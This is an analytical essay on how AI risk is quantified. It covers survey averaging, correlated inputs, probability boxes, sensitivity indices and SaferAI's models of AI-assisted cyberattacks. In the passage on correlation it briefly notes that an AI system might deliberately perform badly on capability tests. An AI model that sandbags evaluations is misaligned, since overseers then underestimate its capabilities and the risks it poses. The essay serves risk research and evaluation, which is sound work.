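Another reader proposed a bet that illustrates the same point. Coin A is fair, while coin B is equally likely to be one that lands heads 2% of the time or one that lands heads 98% of the time. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%, so the bet gains $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds implies a chance of only 9% and an average loss of $11. A player who faced a newly chosen coin B each time would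 win about a quarter of the rounds, and so should accept the bet.

Froolow replied that both averages are defensible, that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and that any single number leaves out what matters. He compared the problem to a house that may have faulty wiring. If one electrician did the work, the risk of fire is 50% a year, and if another did, it is 1%. Knowing the average risk is less useful than finding out who wired the house, because the owner should replace the first electrician's wiring but do very little about the second's.

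The reply is right about the value of finding out, but that doesn't justify the 1.6% estimate. An owner who has to buy insurance before anyone can inspect the wiring needs the arithmetic mean. There are respectable arguments for averaging the odds when combining people's opinions, but most of the 5,000 runs combine answers that no single person gave. The average risk is 9.65% if the runs are treated as possible worlds. We can't treat them as opinions and also conclude that we probably live in a low-risk world because half of them fall below 3%.

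The essay's method comes from a problem in which the average is misleading. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) asked why we see no other civilisations when common estimates imply there should be many. In their simplest example, the probability that a civilisation arises around a given star is the product of nine factors, each estimated at 0.1, which gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is 100, and an empty galaxy is almost impossible. If each factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the probability of an empty galaxy is about a fifth.

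The average in that example is a number of civilisations, but the puzzle is about the probability that there are none. A few crowded galaxies can keep the average high even if many are empty. Each run of Froolow's model already produces a probability of the event in question, so averaging the runs gives the overall probability of that event.

### Mixing answers from different people

Drawing the six answers separately assumes that someone's optimism about one question is unrelated to their optimism about the next. A reader illustrated the effect of this assumption with two equally weighted people, one who gives 10% for each of the six steps and one who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation mixes their answers, the mean falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%, because nearly every run includes at least one 10%.

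Froolow acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", but he thought the correlations in his survey were too weak to change the conclusion. The survey had more correlations than chance would produce, mostly involving the question about alignment. He also compared the simulation with the results of multiplying each respondent's own answers together, and judged an error of about 50% tolerable when people already disagree by factors of ten or more.

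Keeping each person's answers together matters more than Froolow allowed. It raises the arithmetic mean from 9.65% to 17.3%, although some of the difference may come from respondents who skipped questions. Weak correlations between answers can have this effect because six questions form 15 pairs. The geometric mean rises less, from 1.6% to 2.3%, so the change weakens Froolow's estimate of the total risk more than his general point that many combinations of answers give a low risk.

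Mixing the answers also creates low-risk runs that don't correspond to any respondent. Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one probability below 10%, and together they gave 19 such answers. Mixed with other people's answers, these 19 would put at least one probability below 10% into at least about 38% of runs. Froolow found that removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%, and he accepted this as an important limitation he had overlooked.

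### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

Even a simulation that kept each person's answers together might not show how likely we are to be in a low-risk world. Suppose one person thinks survival depends on something like a fair coin toss, so she gives a 50% risk in every world she considers possible. Another thinks the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 99% risk, and considers these equally likely. Both would answer 50%, so a survey that records only this number would miss that the second person sees a 50% chance of being in a low-risk world, while the first sees none.

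The spread between respondents also depends on who answers and how they read the questions. Froolow reported that respondents interpreted "alignment" differently, and that he hadn't let them give distributions. If everyone had answered 50%, his method would have shown no uncertainty, even if each respondent had been very unsure.

Froolow conceded that his results describe what a particular community believes, and that they are wrong to the extent that the community is wrong. He maintained that the mechanism would work with any inputs uncertain by a factor of ten or more. It does work, but only when the inputs reflect uncertainty about the actual probabilities, and a survey that collects single-number answers shows only how much respondents disagree. His estimate also doesn't summarize what his respondents believed, since almost all of them put the overall risk above his figure of 1.6%.

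The claim would be stronger if the low-risk and high-risk cases corresponded to a fact that someone could investigate, as they do in his wiring example, where the fact is who did the work. An AI risk model could do the same by specifying, for instance, whether methods that align today's systems will also work on much more capable ones. Experts would then estimate each later step under both assumptions, and the analyst would assign each assumption a branch weight.

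### Two kinds of dependence

The AND rule doesn't require the events to be independent, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. But the analyst may be uncertain about several of those probabilities for the same reason, which makes the uncertainties correlated.

In the simple hospital model, the 0.5 probability of spreading the software is an average of 0.7, if the AI model's laboratory skill carries over to live networks, and 0.3, if it doesn't. Suppose the same question affects entry, which has a probability of 0.60 if the skill carries over and 0.28 if it doesn't. The average for entry is still 0.44, and the backups still fail with probability 0.4:

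| Laboratory skill | Entry | Spreading | Backup failure | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries over | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 16.8% |
| Doesn't carry over | 0.28 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.4% |

The mean risk is 10.1%, but multiplying the column averages gives 8.8%. The AND rule is correct within each row. The error comes from averaging the columns separately before multiplying, which allows for cases where the skill carries over at one step but not the other.

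An expert can also allow for the correlation in a single answer. If the group has already got in, the skill probably carries over, and the weight on that assumption should rise from 0.5 to 0.30 / 0.44, or 0.68. The probability of spreading, given entry, is then 0.68 × 0.7 + 0.32 × 0.3, or about 0.57, and 0.44 × 0.57 × 0.4 gives the correct 10.1%. An analyst who receives 0.57 shouldn't also add a correlation, because that would count the same effect twice. The elicitation questions therefore have to specify whether experts should treat the success of earlier steps as evidence about the world.

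Sometimes the experts supply unconditional probabilities instead, by estimating each event separately and ignoring the others. Those numbers don't determine the probability that all the events occur, but they do limit it. The limits are called the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n events) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If three events each have a probability of 0.8, each one fails to occur 20% of the time. If those failures never coincide, at least one event fails to occur 60% of the time, so all three occur with probability 0.4. If the failures always coincide, all three occur with probability 0.8. If the events are independent, all three occur with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, which is much closer to the bottom of the range than the top.

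The bounds widen as the chain grows. If six events each have a probability of 0.8, the probability that all of them occur can be anywhere from 0% to 80%. Multiplying the six estimates gives 26%, but if an analyst has mistaken unconditional estimates for conditional ones, the analyst cannot tell from the estimates alone whether 26% is too high or too low.

### Ways to represent correlation

Ten inputs have 45 pairwise correlations. Jackson and colleagues warn that modelling these correlations can add parameters so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. The available methods for doing so differ mainly in how many extra judgments they require.

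One method is to add the common cause to the Bayesian network. In the three-step example, this could be a variable for whether defences are weak or strong, each with probability 0.5. Suppose that each step takes its high value of 0.9 with probability 0.8 if defences are weak and 0.2 if they are strong. The average probability of each step is then 0.74 with weak defences and 0.26 with strong ones, so the mean risk is (0.74³ + 0.26³) / 2, or 21%.

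This method gives a reason for the correlation, which experts can dispute and evidence can change. For example, a test showing that defences are weak would raise the estimates for all three steps at once. But the analyst has to identify the cause of the correlation to use it.

Murray and colleagues describe a source of error that could affect every model in a set. If tests understate what an AI system can do, because the testers didn't try hard enough or the system deliberately performed badly, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. The researchers expect this possibility to affect the estimates more than any other parameter once analysts include it.

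A *copula* is a rule for correlating the inputs' random draws while leaving each input's own distribution unchanged. It doesn't explain why the inputs are correlated. With the common Gaussian copula, the program draws a set of correlated numbers from bell curves, converts each number into a percentile, and takes the value at that percentile of the corresponding input's distribution. In the three-step example, a correlation of 0.6 between each pair of bell-curve numbers raises the mean risk from 12.5% to about 22%.

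A copula for ten inputs may need a correlation for each of the 45 pairs, and these correlations have to be compatible. For example, if one input moves closely with two others, those two can't move strongly in opposite directions. The choice of copula matters too, because two copulas with the same overall correlation can differ in how often several inputs are extremely high at once. Murray and colleagues decided against copulas for simplicity.

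SaferAI's procedure requires no extra judgments. On each pass, the program picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and draws every input from that expert's distributions. If the expert is pessimistic about several steps, that pessimism therefore affects all of them in the same pass.

Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave probabilities for all six premises. Drawing the probability for each premise separately from those nine gives a mean risk of 5.6%, while drawing all six from the same reviewer each time gives 11.2%. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave high probabilities for most premises, account for almost three quarters of the higher figure. Separate draws would usually combine some of their answers with much lower ones from other reviewers.

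SaferAI's rule preserves the correlation that comes from differences between experts, but not any correlation within one expert's uncertainty. If an expert is unsure whether laboratory skill carries over, her values for entry and spreading should rise or fall together, yet the program draws them independently once it has picked her. The rule would therefore make no difference if the panel had one member, or if all the experts gave the same distributions. Murray and colleagues also note that they don't model the link between the probability of success and the number of attackers, although more criminals would presumably try an attack that usually works.

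When the experts on a panel disagree widely, SaferAI's rule is clearly better than mixing their answers. A common cause is better for the few links that matter most, because it also covers doubts that every expert shares. A copula is useful for testing how much the result changes under several strengths of correlation, even when nobody can justify a particular strength.

### Probability boxes

All these methods require a distribution for each input, and an analyst may have no good reason to choose one over another. An expert who says only that a probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9 hasn't said that every value in between is equally likely. A *probability box*, or p-box, avoids that choice by setting limits on the distribution.

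An ordinary cumulative curve gives the probability that a quantity is at or below each possible value. A p-box has two such curves, one for the highest probability consistent with the available information and one for the lowest. Suppose the analyst knows that an input lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and has a mean of 0.5. The probability that it is at or below 0.2 could be zero, for instance if the input is always 0.5. It could be as high as 57%, if the input is 0.2 in 57% of cases and 0.9 in the rest. Assuming a flat distribution would give a single figure of 12.5%, which is far more precise than the information justifies.

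P-boxes can also allow for unknown dependence. In the original three-step example, each step is 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance. If the analyst assumes nothing about how the steps are related, the probability that the risk is below 1% could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. It is 50% both when the steps are independent and when they always move together, so comparing only those two cases would make the figure look much more certain than it is.

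The mean risk in the same example could be anywhere from 4.5% to 36.5%. The lowest value occurs when every draw contains one or two high values, and the highest when the three steps are always all high or all low. These limits would hold even if the analyst knew only that each step's probability lay between 0.1 and 0.9 with a mean of 0.5.

Such wide bounds are the main drawback of the method, and they are only as reliable as the ranges and means used to calculate them. Murray and colleagues considered the wider family of methods that use imprecise probabilities and noted that the calculations can be demanding. Bounds can still answer some questions without requiring a distribution or a correlation. In the three-step example, the bounds show that the expected risk is below 40%, but not whether it is below 10%.

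## Finding which judgments cause the spread

A Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain a risk estimate is, but not which inputs make it uncertain. *Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs over their whole ranges and attributes a share of the spread in the result to each one. Murray and colleagues list this as a use of risk models, because further evaluations of AI systems help most where the uncertainty is largest. A tornado chart gives only part of the answer because it varies one input at a time and holds the others at their starting values.

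### Sobol indices

The most common method measures spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In the three-step example, the probability of each step is independently either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance. The mean risk is 12.5% and the variance is 0.0533.

Suppose the analyst learns the value for one step. If it is 0.9, the expected risk rises to 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5%, and if it is 0.1, the expected risk falls to 2.5%. The variance of these two expectations is 0.01, or 19% of the total. This share is the step's *first-order Sobol index*:

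Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result, Xᵢ is the input, and E[Y | Xᵢ] is the mean result once the input is known. The index is the share of the variance in Y that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned only the value of Xᵢ.

The three first-order indices add up to 0.56. The other 44% of the variance comes from interactions, because a step matters far more when the probabilities of the other steps are high. Raising one step's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the risk from 8.1% to 72.9% if both other steps are at 0.9, but only from 0.1% to 0.9% if both are at 0.1.

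| Source of variance | Share for each | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps (three) | 19% | 56% |
| Interactions between two steps (three pairs) | 12% | 36% |
| Interaction among all three | 8% | 8% |

The *total index* includes every interaction that involves the input:

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

An input's total index is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the value of every other input. For each step it is 0.19 + 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.08, or about 0.50 when the terms are not rounded first. The total indices add up to 1.5 because each interaction is counted once for every input involved in it. An analyst can safely fix an input at its average if its total index is close to zero. A low first-order index doesn't justify this, because the input may act mainly through interactions.

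Interactions are large here because the inputs vary by a factor of nine. The interaction is much smaller in the simple hospital model if the email probability varies evenly between 0.2 and 0.4 and the probability of backup failure between 0.2 and 0.6. Backup failure then accounts for 87% of the variance, the email route for 12%, and their interaction for 1%.

An analyst can estimate both indices from pairs of simulation runs. For the first-order index, the two runs have the same value for one input and independently drawn values for the others, and the index is the covariance of their results divided by the variance of the results. For the total index, the two runs differ only in that input, and the index is half the average squared difference between their results, divided by the same variance. An efficient design for *k* inputs and *N* samples needs N × (k + 2) runs, so an analysis with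 ten inputs and 5,000 samples requires 60,000 runs.

### Carlsmith's reviewers again

The same calculation works for the nine reviewers who gave probabilities for all six of Carlsmith's premises. The next table draws the answer to each premise separately, and its last column repeats the analysis for the logarithm of the risk:

| Premise | First-order index | Total index | Share of variance in log risk |
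|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.21 | 0.40 | 32% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.17 | 0.34 | 56% |
| High-impact failures | 0.13 | 0.28 | 6% |
| Timelines | 0.07 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Incentives | 0.07 | 0.16 | 3% |
| Catastrophe | 0.02 | 0.05 | 1% |

Ranking the judgments by Sobol index gives the same order as the tornado chart, but a third of the variance comes from interactions between judgments, which the chart could not show. Settling the disagreement about disempowerment would remove only about a fifth of the variance.

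Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the interactions disappear and the shares add up to 100%. Alignment difficulty then ranks first, as it did in the ranking by ratios, mostly because of Thorstad's answer of 0.1%. An analyst who reports "the most important input" should therefore state which scale the ranking uses.

Separate draws also ignore the correlations between one person's answers. With correlated inputs, Sobol indices no longer divide up the variance. If the three steps in the earlier example always moved together, knowing one would be enough to work out the result, so every first-order index would be 1. Every total index would be 0, because any step could be worked out from the other two.

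One way round this is to treat the choice of expert as another input. Suppose one expert's simulated risks average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and another's average 15% with a standard deviation of 6 points. With equal weights, the variance between the experts is 25 and the average variance within them is (4 + 36) / 2 = 20, both in squared percentage points. Disagreement between the experts causes 25 / (25 + 20) = 56% of the spread, and their own uncertainty causes the rest.

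### Borgonovo's delta

Variance is a poor summary when a few extreme results dominate it. *Borgonovo's delta* compares whole distributions instead. The analyst fixes one input at a value, draws the resulting distribution of risk, and measures the area between this curve and the original one. Delta is half that area, averaged over the input's possible values:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ | f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ) | dy ]

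Delta ranges from 0, if learning the input would not change the distribution, to 1. In the three-step example, the four possible risks have probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, from highest risk to lowest. If one step is known to be 0.9, these probabilities become 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0. Each probability has changed by 1/8, so half the sum of the changes is 0.25. Fixing the step at 0.1 gives the same figure, so each step has a delta of 0.25. Deltas do not have to add up to 1.

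The two measures can rank the same uncertainties in opposite orders. Suppose an analyst is unsure about two parts of a yearly loss. The routine part is equally likely to be $0 or $1 billion, and the rare part has a 1% chance of being $10 billion and is otherwise zero. The rare part causes 80% of the variance, but its delta is only 0.02 because learning its value hardly ever changes the forecast much. The routine part has a delta of 0.5 because learning its value nearly always changes the forecast.

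Delta is the better choice when the analyst wants to know where the result is likely to lie, especially if the distribution is very lopsided. Its value is the same whether the result is measured in dollars or in the logarithm of dollars, so the choice of scale cannot change the ranking. But delta is a poor choice for someone worried mainly about the $10 billion loss, because that loss barely affects it. It is also harder to estimate, since the analyst has to reconstruct whole curves from a limited number of draws.

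### Morris screening

Some models take minutes or hours per run, or have so many inputs that Sobol indices would be impractical. *Morris screening* finds the inputs that matter with far fewer runs. The analyst starts from a random combination of values, changes one input by a fixed amount, recalculates, and then changes the next input from there until each has moved once. Every change gives an *elementary effect*:

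elementary effect = (new result − old result) / change in the input

After about ten such paths from different starting points, the analyst calculates the average size and the standard deviation of each input's effects. The average size shows how much the input matters. The standard deviation shows whether its effect depends on the values of the other inputs or on its own starting value.

In the three-step example, the effect of one step is the product of the other two, which is 0.81, 0.09 or 0.01. These effects have an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so screening clearly shows that the steps interact. For a model with 50 inputs, screening with ten paths takes 510 runs, compared with 260,000 for Sobol indices with 5,000 samples. However, screening doesn't divide the spread into shares.

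AI risk models that only multiply a dozen numbers run quickly, but their inputs are slow and expensive to collect. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's later summary of its work, puts the cost of human estimates for one scenario at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks. An analyst could first vary each input over a rough range, then ask experts only about the inputs that most affect the result. If a rough range were much too narrow, though, the analyst might discard an important input.

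### SaferAI's nine cyberattack models

In December 2025 SaferAI published the main attempt so far to apply such methods to AI risk. Its nine models cover attacks from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a state agency that steals missile designs. Each model multiplies four factors:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For ransomware attacks carried out without AI on small companies, the best guesses are 10 groups, 200 attempts per group each year, a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds, and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of up to 14 steps.

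SaferAI calculated each model at three levels of AI capability. At the *baseline*, AI gives attackers no useful help. The *state-of-the-art* level represents the best systems of late 2025. The *saturated* level represents a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest tasks SaferAI selected from Cybench and from BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. At the latter two levels, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI.

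Estimated risk rose in most scenarios at the state-of-the-art level, with the largest proportional increase for the amateur's invoice fraud. The simulated experts, personas played by a language model, thought AI already helped such criminals research their victims and write personal emails. Estimates rose further at the saturated level. For example, in the scenario of a state-backed attack on a large electricity company, the simulated experts thought 2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated break-ins but a saturated system probably could.

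The size of the increase depended heavily on who supplied the estimates. For ransomware against small companies, the one scenario that humans also estimated, the human experts expected a much larger rise in risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. Their results were also so lopsided that the mean lay above the range containing the middle half of the simulated risks. The simulated experts' results for the same scenario were:

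| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the art | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Saturated | $30 million | $196 million | $2.91 billion |

Whether uncertainty grows with capability depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. As capability increases, the gap between the percentiles widens from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but the ratio between them falls from about 200 to about 100. SaferAI's conclusion that uncertainty almost always grows with capability refers to the difference in dollars.

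### No dominant factor

SaferAI calculated Borgonovo's delta for the four factors in every scenario and at every level. No single factor explained the distribution of total risk, so the researchers concluded that all four contribute about equally. That result isn't enough to support the conclusion, because it could also occur if the factors contributed very unequally.

The published percentiles for the ransomware scenario allow a rough check. If the logarithms of the factors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, each factor's share of the variance is proportional to the square of log(95th percentile / 5th percentile). Using the cost of recovery as the damage, the simulated experts' estimates give:

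| Factor | Ratio, state of the art | Share | Ratio, saturated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 16 | 27% | 12 | 31% |
| Attempts per attacker | 8 | 16% | 10 | 26% |
| Probability of success | 34 | 45% | 13 | 33% |
| Recovery cost | 7 | 13% | 4 | 10% |

No factor causes more than half the spread, which supports SaferAI's main finding. But at the state-of-the-art level, the probability of success contributes more than three times as much as the recovery cost. The approximation seems adequate, since it implies that the 95th percentile of yearly recovery losses is about 200 times the 5th, close to the published ratio of about 225.

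Two features of SaferAI's method could also make the deltas look more alike than they should. The program draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so a very high number of attackers suggests which expert it picked, and therefore what the other three factors are. The delta for the number of attackers then includes some of the other factors' influence. The probability of success also combines many steps, so its single delta can't show which step deserves more research.

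### Shapley attribution

SaferAI also asked which factors account for the *change* in risk when attackers gain access to AI. It used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The analyst switches the factors one after another from their baseline values to their values with AI, and records how much each switch changes the result. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order of switching.

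If the analyst measures each factor's contribution in dollars, the result depends on the order in which the analyst changes the factors. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, quadruples the probability of success and raises the damage by a quarter, which together raise a loss from $100 million to $1 billion. Doubling the attackers adds $100 million if it happens first and $500 million if it happens last.

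SaferAI avoided this by attributing the change in the logarithm of the risk. If B is a factor's mean at baseline, U is its mean with AI, and R is the product of the other factors at that moment, the factor's contribution is

log(U × R) − log(B × R) = log(U / B)

R cancels, so the contribution is the same in every order and there is nothing to average. The Shapley value is simply the logarithm of the factor's own gain. SaferAI then divides each value by the sum of their absolute sizes to get percentages:

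| Factor | Gain | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | × 2 | 0.30 | 30% |
| Attempts per attacker | × 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Probability of success | × 4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| Damage per success | × 1.25 | 0.10 | 10% |

These percentages don't measure uncertainty, because they are calculated only from the means. If the experts' estimates of the number of attempts differed by a factor of 100 but had the same mean with and without AI, attempts would still get 0%. If the experts all agreed that AI would exactly double the number of attackers, attackers would get a large share without causing any of the spread. The Shapley shares are therefore useful to a company deciding which safeguard would do most to prevent an increase in risk, while delta or the Sobol indices are more useful for deciding which estimate to improve.

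No factor consistently accounted for most of the change across the nine models, although the number of attempts per attacker never had the largest effect. The simulated experts thought that more attempts would attract the police and require infrastructure that criminals lack. Five of the attack steps tended to have more influence than the others, including the initial break-in, gaining administrator rights and spreading through the network, but their ranking varied between scenarios.

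The order also changed with capability. In the human estimates for ransomware at the state-of-the-art level, gaining administrator rights accounts for most of the increase in the probability of success, while spreading through the network accounts for little. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports that the contributions are more even at the saturated level. A safeguard that blocks help with gaining administrator rights might therefore reduce the risk from later systems less.

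### Scenarios in which AI seemed to lower the risk

The estimated risk fell at the state-of-the-art level in only two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead attackers, but they expected the most capable attackers to limit such problems, which suggests only a small fall in risk.

The narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which SaferAI also blames, could have caused a much larger fall. In the earlier example of attempts per year, the best guess was 300, the limits were 100 and 900, and the mean was 367. Suppose a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the limits to 200 and 400. The mean is now

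(200 + 4 × 300 + 400) / 6 = 300

which is 18% lower, although the expert expects no change in the most likely value. If the same thing happened to all four factors, the risk would fall by 1 − 0.82⁴, or 55%. Shapley attribution would then assign a quarter of the fall to each factor, as though AI had made the attackers worse at everything. In the espionage model, all four factors did in fact fall at the state-of-the-art level.

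The problem probably affects other models too. SaferAI found negative contributions from individual factors in three more, covering data theft, the sale of stolen passwords and attacks that overload websites, and attributes them to the same causes. Increases in other factors hid these contributions in the totals, so the models may understate how much AI raises the risk. An analyst could test whether the narrower range causes a negative contribution by keeping the shape of the baseline range and moving only its peak to the new best guess. If the negative contribution disappeared, the narrower range would have caused it.

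Another warning sign was that the simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them it could solve all the easier ones too. The human experts' estimates of total risk always rose with the difficulty of the task. That may reflect better judgment, but SaferAI notes that the humans saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily.

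SaferAI calls its results illustrative and warns against using the numbers directly for decisions without further validation. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* adds that nobody has yet checked the models against data on real incidents. The researchers still think the results can help answer relative and directional questions, such as which risks to address first. That view seems too optimistic for the eight scenarios estimated only by simulated experts, because in two of them the shape of the ranges may have reversed the direction of the estimated effect.

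### Which capability level applies now

The state-of-the-art level is out of date, at least on Cybench. SaferAI based it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of the benchmark's 42 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks Anthropic gave it, on the first attempt every time, according to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100%.

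SaferAI's cautious rule counts untested tasks as failures. Under that rule, Mythos Preview can solve the 35 easiest Cybench tasks, which puts it at the ninth of SaferAI's ten difficulty levels. It misses the saturated level, which requires the 38th task, only because Anthropic left seven tasks out. For practical purposes, the saturated level now applies on Cybench.

BountyBench is harder to judge. The study's best score, 12.5%, came from an OpenAI coding agent in 2025. The five tasks it solved ranged from the third easiest to the 41st easiest in SaferAI's ranking, so SaferAI had to convert this uneven record into a single level. It added up the five ranks and got 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so it treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. SaferAI acknowledged that this level was probably too low because the public leaderboard lacked newer models.

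Later models are better at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the observation that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and in September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models yet for cyber tasks. But strength on other benchmarks doesn't mean that a model has saturated BountyBench, so only a new BountyBench score could show which level applies there.

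The gap matters because, in the human estimates, the risk is much more sensitive to BountyBench than to Cybench. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggests that BountyBench tasks are harder and more realistic. SaferAI may also have contributed to the difference by linking the numbers of attackers and attempts, which have no upper limit, to BountyBench. Applying the saturated level to both benchmarks could therefore overstate the risk from current systems.

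It could also overstate the risk because the models assume that attackers can use the AI freely, but Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. SaferAI suggests multiplying by the probability that attackers get unrestricted access, but left this factor out because determined attackers could still get around most safeguards in 2025.

For ransomware against small companies, the choice between the state-of-the-art and saturated levels matters less than the uncertainty within either. In the simulated experts' estimates, the most likely loss is roughly twice as high at the saturated level, but the 95th percentile at each level is at least about 100 times the 5th.

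## Changing the structure of the model

The tests described so far change a model's numbers but keep its steps and links. Analysts may also be wrong about which steps, links and pathways the model should contain, a problem they call *structural uncertainty*. Changing the structure can affect the result more than changing any single input.

Suppose a harm requires three steps, each with probability 0.5. The analyst then finds a second, independent route to the same harm with three similar steps, or instead adds a 5% allowance for routes that nobody has thought of:

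| Structure | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 0.5³ | 12.5% |
| Three steps, plus a second route of the same kind | 1 − 0.875² | 23.4% |
| Three steps, plus 5% for unmodelled routes | 1 − 0.875 × 0.95 | 16.9% |

The analyst would have to raise one input from 0.5 to 0.94 to match the effect of the second route. A third route would bring the risk to 33%. Changing a single input could not raise the risk that far, because making one step certain raises it only to 25%.

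These figures are for independent routes. If both routes begin with the same step, the risk is 21.9%, and if they share two steps, it is 18.8%.

### Routes nobody has modelled

The 5% allowance is the "leak" term from the first section, the probability that the harm occurs even though none of the modelled causes is present. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026), which concerns small businesses, includes one in a formula called a noisy OR:

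P(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here each *s* is the probability that a cause, when present, produces the effect by itself. For the financial barriers variable, the leak averages 4%, with a 95% range from about 0.1% to 14%. The paper's general example of a leak also averages 4%, so the figure looks more like a convention than a measurement.

Murray and colleagues set the leak, the probability that causes outside the model produce the outcome, to zero for simplicity. Zero is also an estimate, and an implausibly low one, but any other figure would have been hard to defend. The leak matters more when the modelled risk is small. Adding a 5% leak to Carlsmith's 5.1% almost doubles it, to 9.9%. If the modelled routes had a combined probability of 0.1%, the same leak would bring the total to 5.1%, nearly all of it a guess about unknown causes.

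A model can also leave out whole scenarios. Murray and colleagues covered fewer scenarios because each one needed so much detail before it could be estimated, and they acknowledge a bias towards historically common attacks. Experts had suggested more novel combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with an AI-driven worm. The researchers expected such cases to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months.

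Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe enough. An incomplete model gives a true lower bound only if the probabilities it includes aren't too high. If it omits two routes to harm but greatly overestimates the probability of one step, the errors could cancel out, or the estimate could exceed the true risk.

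### The multiple-stage objection

Carlsmith's premises form a single chain, and some critics think that long chains make a risk look smaller than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the general case in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example was "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", a 2015 article by the forecaster Nate Silver. Silver gave Donald Trump about an even chance at each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, for an overall chance of less than 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

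Yudkowsky's explanation has three parts. People don't update enough on the earlier stages, because imagining that Trump has won four of them changes their view less than watching him do it. They also overlook other routes, so they treat some stages as necessary when they aren't, although Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Silver's case. Finally, in a passage Kaufman quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Yudkowsky says people tend to choose middling probabilities.

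The earlier three-step example shows how much failing to update can matter. In that example, one unresolved question made all three steps either 90% or 10% likely, with equal chance, so the true risk was 36.5%. An expert who updates fully should answer 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and 89% for the third. An expert who moves only half as far from 50% each time answers 50%, 66% and 70%, which multiply to 23%.

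Small errors in the same direction also compound. If each of Carlsmith's first five probabilities were a tenth lower than it should be, the correct overall probability would be 8.7% instead of 5.1%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that warnings about overconfidence can make the problem worse. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination, which implied about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the party convention. Either figure might have sounded overconfident by itself. A forecaster who refuses to go above 80% at any stage can't give a ten-stage event more than an 11% chance, however likely it is.

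Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith's report. In his view, the six premises make catastrophe look like an unlikely outcome that requires all six to hold. He regards catastrophe as the default and thinks several things must go right to prevent it.

One response is that the AND rule is sound when the probabilities are conditional, so any fault lies in the estimates or in a step that isn't necessary. Kaufman argued this in a reply added to *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people's bodies so that doctors could one day revive them) works. He said that all his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps. This answers the complaint about conditioning if he adjusted them far enough, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing routes.

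The objection also depends on the errors leaning in one direction. If experts overestimate the probabilities of steps as often and by as much as they underestimate them, and their errors are independent, the product is correct on average. The Trump example can't show that experts usually underestimate, because Yudkowsky chose it after the forecast had failed.

Better evidence comes from people who estimate both the steps and the total directly. For both Froolow's respondents and Kokotajlo, the chain of steps gave a lower figure than the direct estimate, as Yudkowsky would predict. This doesn't show which figure is more accurate, and a direct estimate may include routes that the chain leaves out. A large gap is a good reason to ask the expert which step seems too low or which route is missing.

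### Dividing the argument the other way

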